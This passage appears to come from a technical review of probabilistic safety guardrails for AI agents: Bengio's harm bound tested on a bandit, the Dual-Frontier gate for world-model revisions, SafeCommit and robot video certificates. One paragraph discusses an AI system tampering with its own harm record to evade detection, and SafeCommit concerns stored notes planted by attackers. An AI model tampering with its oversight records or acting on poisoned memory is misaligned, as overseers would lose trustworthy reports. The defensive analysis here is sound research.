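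| Average over all theories | None at low C, many at higher C | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Highest among kept theories, α near 1 | Many | Higher at first, but falls at C = 10% because episodes end early |
| Highest among kept theories, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail rejects almost every arm |
| Bound for independent observations | Few | Low, for the same reason |

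With intermediate values of α, the bound performed much like the plain average, sometimes doing better on both explosions and reward and sometimes worse on both.

The guarantee applies only when the guardrail is extremely cautious. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee if α is above about 0.001. At the first step, all the theories are equally probable, and the number the guardrail keeps is 1/α, up to all 1,024. It keeps ten if α is 0.1, but all of them if α is small enough to give any guarantee.

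When all the theories are kept, the bound comes from the theory in which every feature adds to the reward. At C = 10%, an arm then passes only if it has at most two of the ten features. About 57% of episodes have no such arm, so the guardrail rejects every arm at the first step and the agent never gets the observations that could rule out the worst theories.

An episode can be unsafe even when the harm at each step is estimated perfectly. If every action had a 10% chance of harm, the bandit would explode in 93% of 25-step episodes. Keeping the episode risk below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per step. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore sets one limit for each prediction its guardrail releases and another for the whole deployment. Both are measured against a policy of always abstaining. The paper warns that the threshold needs a separate analysis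 where abstaining is risky.

### Did the bound hold?

Bengio and colleagues also compared the bound directly with the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, without a guardrail or explosions. The bound is guaranteed to be high enough at least 1 − α/P of the time, where P is the prior probability of the true theory. For larger values of α, it was high enough much more often than guaranteed.

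This is weak evidence in the bound's favour, because the guaranteed rate is zero or negative once α exceeds 0.001. When α was large, the bound usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true harm probability of 50%, so its high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions.

The bound thus had good marginal coverage but poor conditional coverage in the cases where an error matters most. This is probably because any given arm is that dangerous under only a few theories, so a guardrail that keeps only a handful of theories will usually miss the relevant ones. Choosing arms at random also makes the test easier than real use, since a reward-seeking agent would choose the dangerous arms more often.

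A small enough α avoids this problem, because keeping the true theory protects every action, dangerous or not. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution, because the guardrail assumes that the true distribution is on its list.

### Too much caution, or the wrong theories

The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour, which would give it evidence without risky experiments.

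Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, hopes that more computing power will tighten safety bounds by making estimates of the posteriors more accurate. That may help with realistic problems, where the posteriors can't be calculated exactly. But the bandit is small enough for exact calculation, and the guardrail was still far too cautious because it had too few observations.

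The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing from the list. It argues that checking whether the true theory is on the list would amount to checking whether the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was meant to solve.

The objection is sound, and Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but the only theories considered are that heads has a probability of 60% or of 40%. The posterior swings between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely often. If the two theories made different predictions about harm, the guardrail's bound could swing too. The bandit experiment doesn't test this problem, because its list of theories always includes the true one.

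Taking the maximum has an advantage over taking the average when the record of harm can be falsified. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data until someone tampers with the record, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block a first attempt to tamper.

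### When to accept a world model's advice

The gate in *Dual-Frontier* asks whether changing the agent's plan would be an improvement, not whether an action is safe. The agent already has a planned action, and a learned world model proposes a different one. The agent switches only if

T = S − B − ξ > 0

S is the predicted gain, estimated from a limited number of simulated runs, and ξ allows for the random error in that estimate. B bounds the difference between the gain in the world model and in the real world. If S is 0.30, B is 0.15 and ξ is 0.10, then T is 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the agent accepts the change. If B were 0.25, T would be −0.05, and the gate would reject the change and mark it as worth checking with more real data.

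Zhu and colleagues set B by split conformal prediction, using errors in the predicted gains of past proposals. General accuracy would be the wrong target, because a model can always be wrong about an irrelevant detail and still predict every gain correctly, and even a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions.

Let α again be the allowed miss rate, this time for B, and let δ be the chance that the estimate of the simulated gain is too high by more than ξ. If neither failure occurs, the simulated gain is at least S − ξ and the true gain is at least S − ξ − B, which is T. An accepted change has a positive T, so it must be an improvement. The agent can therefore accept a change that brings no improvement only if at least one of the failures occurs:

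P(the agent accepts a change and it brings no improvement) ≤ α + δ

The two failures don't have to be independent.

Like other bounds on selected cases, this one limits the share of all proposals that are accepted and turn out to be useless or harmful, not the error rate among accepted proposals. If the agent accepts a share p of proposals, the proof shows only that the error rate among them is at most (α+δ)/p. With α and δ both at 5% and one proposal in five accepted, up to half of the accepted changes could be useless or harmful.

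### Controlled tests of the gate

Zhu and colleagues built small simulated worlds with 16 states, four actions and plans of 4, 8 or 12 steps. They fixed the procedure on 40 worlds, used 80 others for auditing and tested the gate on another 240. Over 11,520 requests, accepting every change with a positive predicted gain caused harm in 5.10% of cases, compared with 0.30% for the gate. The total gain remained positive.

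In another test, agents kept learning under equal budgets of real observations. They made 44 harmful updates without a gate, 10 with a gate that spread its observations evenly, and 4 with a gate that collected observations where a decision was in doubt.

These experiments test the certificate itself, because the true gains are known. The measured errors stayed below their proven bounds, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proven certificate can reject everything when data are scarce. This is because B is the product of the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, the largest reward and H(H−1), where H is the number of steps. For 12 steps, H(H−1) is 132. At a 95% level, the general formula would require about 120,000 observations of each of the 64 combinations of state and action to certify a gain worth a tenth of the maximum return, even if the model matched those observations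 perfectly.

A smaller gain requires even more evidence. In a separate calculation with two possible worlds, halving the true gain from a change roughly quadrupled the number of observations needed to certify it.

However, one audit can serve many decisions. It bounds the transition probabilities for all states and actions at once, so the bound stays valid whichever plans the agent later considers, as long as the world doesn't change. In one test, a shared audit for 200 decisions took 664 observations, while separate audits would have taken 350,400. Most of the saving comes from not repeating the audit 200 times, and the rest from not having to divide the allowed error rate among the decisions.

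### Tool use: the certificate or only task success?

Zhu and colleagues then applied the gate to language models that call software tools. An agent wrote a function call, and the world model Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. They calibrated B on 20% of the requests and tested on the rest. The pessimistic rule used a fixed cut-off on the predicted risk, and the agreement rule used a fixed cut-off on how consistent the world model's outputs were. The table gives average task success over three benchmarks:

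| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Revisions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the world model | 63.5% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Always accept its revision | 50.8% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Pessimistic rule | 75.6% | 76.6% | about 82% |
| Agreement rule | 80.1% | 81.0% | 80% to 83% |
| *Dual-Frontier* gate | 91.6% | 92.0% | 58% |

The paper's figures for the gate's apparently large advantage contradict each other. All the rules supposedly chose between the same two calls for each request, the agent's own call and a revision. On the benchmark BFCL v4 with the Llama agent, always accepting the revision succeeded on 22.5% of requests, so 22.5% of the revisions were right. The gate kept the agent's own call on 44.4% of requests. Even if all of those calls were right and the gate accepted every correct revision, its success rate would be 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%.

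A rule based on the world model's confidence shows the same contradiction. It accepted 99.5% of the revisions on this benchmark, so its success rate could differ from that of always accepting by at most half a percentage point, but the reported rates are 35.1% and 22.5%. Either the rules were applied to different revisions or some of the figures are wrong, so the size of the gate's advantage is unknown.

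Even taken at face value, the benchmark results mainly measure task success, which a gate can raise with an invalid B as long as it rejects more bad revisions than good ones. In the paper's comparison, accepting every revision with a positive S, and ignoring B and ξ, gave success rates of 84.6% and 85.8%. Including the two error terms raised these rates by only six or seven points. The gate was also calibrated on labelled requests from each benchmark, while the rival rules used fixed cut-offs.

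A test of the certificate would count how often the error in the predicted gain exceeded B, and how often the agent accepted a revision that brought no gain. The reported measures give neither number, but they imply a minimum for the second. The Llama agent was already right on 69.1% of BFCL v4 requests, so revisions could improve at most 30.9%. The gate accepted revisions on 55.6%, so on at least 24.7% of requests the agent accepted a revision to a call that was already correct.

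Across the six combinations of agent and benchmark, this minimum ranges from 12% to 36%. The theorem's limit can hold for all of them only if α+δ is at least about 36%, which is far too high for a useful guarantee. Many of these revisions may have harmlessly replaced one correct call with another, but they still count as wrongly accepted under the theorem.

The error rates among accepted revisions are also high. Zhu and colleagues define a selective risk that measures how much reliability the accepted revisions lose compared with the agent's own calls. This risk averaged 28% for the gate with Llama and 18% with Qwen, compared with 71% and 82% for the pessimistic rule. An agent that takes irreversible actions would need a far lower rate than the gate's.

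### What an agent can do instead of stopping

The bandit's guardrail ended an episode when it had rejected every arm, and *Dual-Frontier* falls back on the agent's original plan. An agent could also look for the missing information. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) studies agents that act on stored notes, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. For example, a note might describe a folder as temporary when other people have since started using it.

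Their method lists possible states of the world and uses split conformal prediction to retain the plausible ones. The agent acts only if the action is safe in all of them, much as the harm bound relies on the worst theory it keeps. Otherwise, it first makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder. In simulations with a 5% limit on unsafe actions, the results were:

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action |
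|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random check if needed, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Act only if safe in every retained state | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with up to two targeted checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without checks, the agent met the limit largely by refusing to act. It acted in only 47.2% of episodes. It was unsafe in 2.5% of all episodes, or 5.3% of those in which it acted. With an average of 0.55 checks per episode, it completed almost every task at about the same risk.

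The conditions were favourable because each simulated episode had only three to six possible states and the checks always gave correct answers. Akewar and Ranjan present the experiment as a test of the mechanism, not of deployed agents.

They also left the true state off the list in 10% of episodes, the situation the forum post raised as an objection to the harm bound. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. The agent still never declined to act, because at least one action was safe under every remaining possibility, and nothing in the procedure revealed the omission.

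*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) uses a certificate to decide where a robot's world model needs more data. The model generates a video of what each action would do. The certificate is an action's predicted gain over an alternative, minus a penalty. The penalty is the model's estimated error multiplied by a term that grows when those actions are rare in the training data. The paper measures the result as regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one.

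Unlike the tool-use benchmarks, this study tests whether the certificate ranks decisions correctly. In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, the Spearman correlation between the certificate and regret was −0.67. Part of that correlation comes from pooling models trained on good and poor data; within a single model it was −0.40. The 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. When the same share was chosen by a standard measure of video quality, the chosen decisions had higher regret than the others (0.49 against 0.26).

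When only 0.5% of the training clips departed from the robot's default action, just 4% of decisions passed. Collecting 300 new clips where the data were thinnest cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. In a direct comparison, spreading new clips evenly over all actions did almost as well as targeting them, with a regret of 0.31 against 0.30, because nearly every action lacked data. Targeting had a clearer advantage when the new clips had to cover both well-recorded and poorly recorded settings, where 600 targeted clips did as well as 900 split evenly.

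Kim and colleagues also compared their full method with pessimistic rules that choose the action with the highest lower bound. The strongest of these rules used ten world models. Averaged over four tasks, the results were:

| Share of clips that depart from the default action | Pessimistic rule, ten models | Full method, 4 simulated runs per action | Full method, 16 simulated runs per action |
|---|---|---|---|
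| 0.5% | 0.428 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 5% | 0.236 | 0.192 | 0.178 |
| 25% | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.107 |

In the main comparison, the full method uses 16 simulated runs per action, while the pessimistic rules use only four. When both use four, the full method's advantage nearly disappears with plentiful data but remains clear with scarce data.
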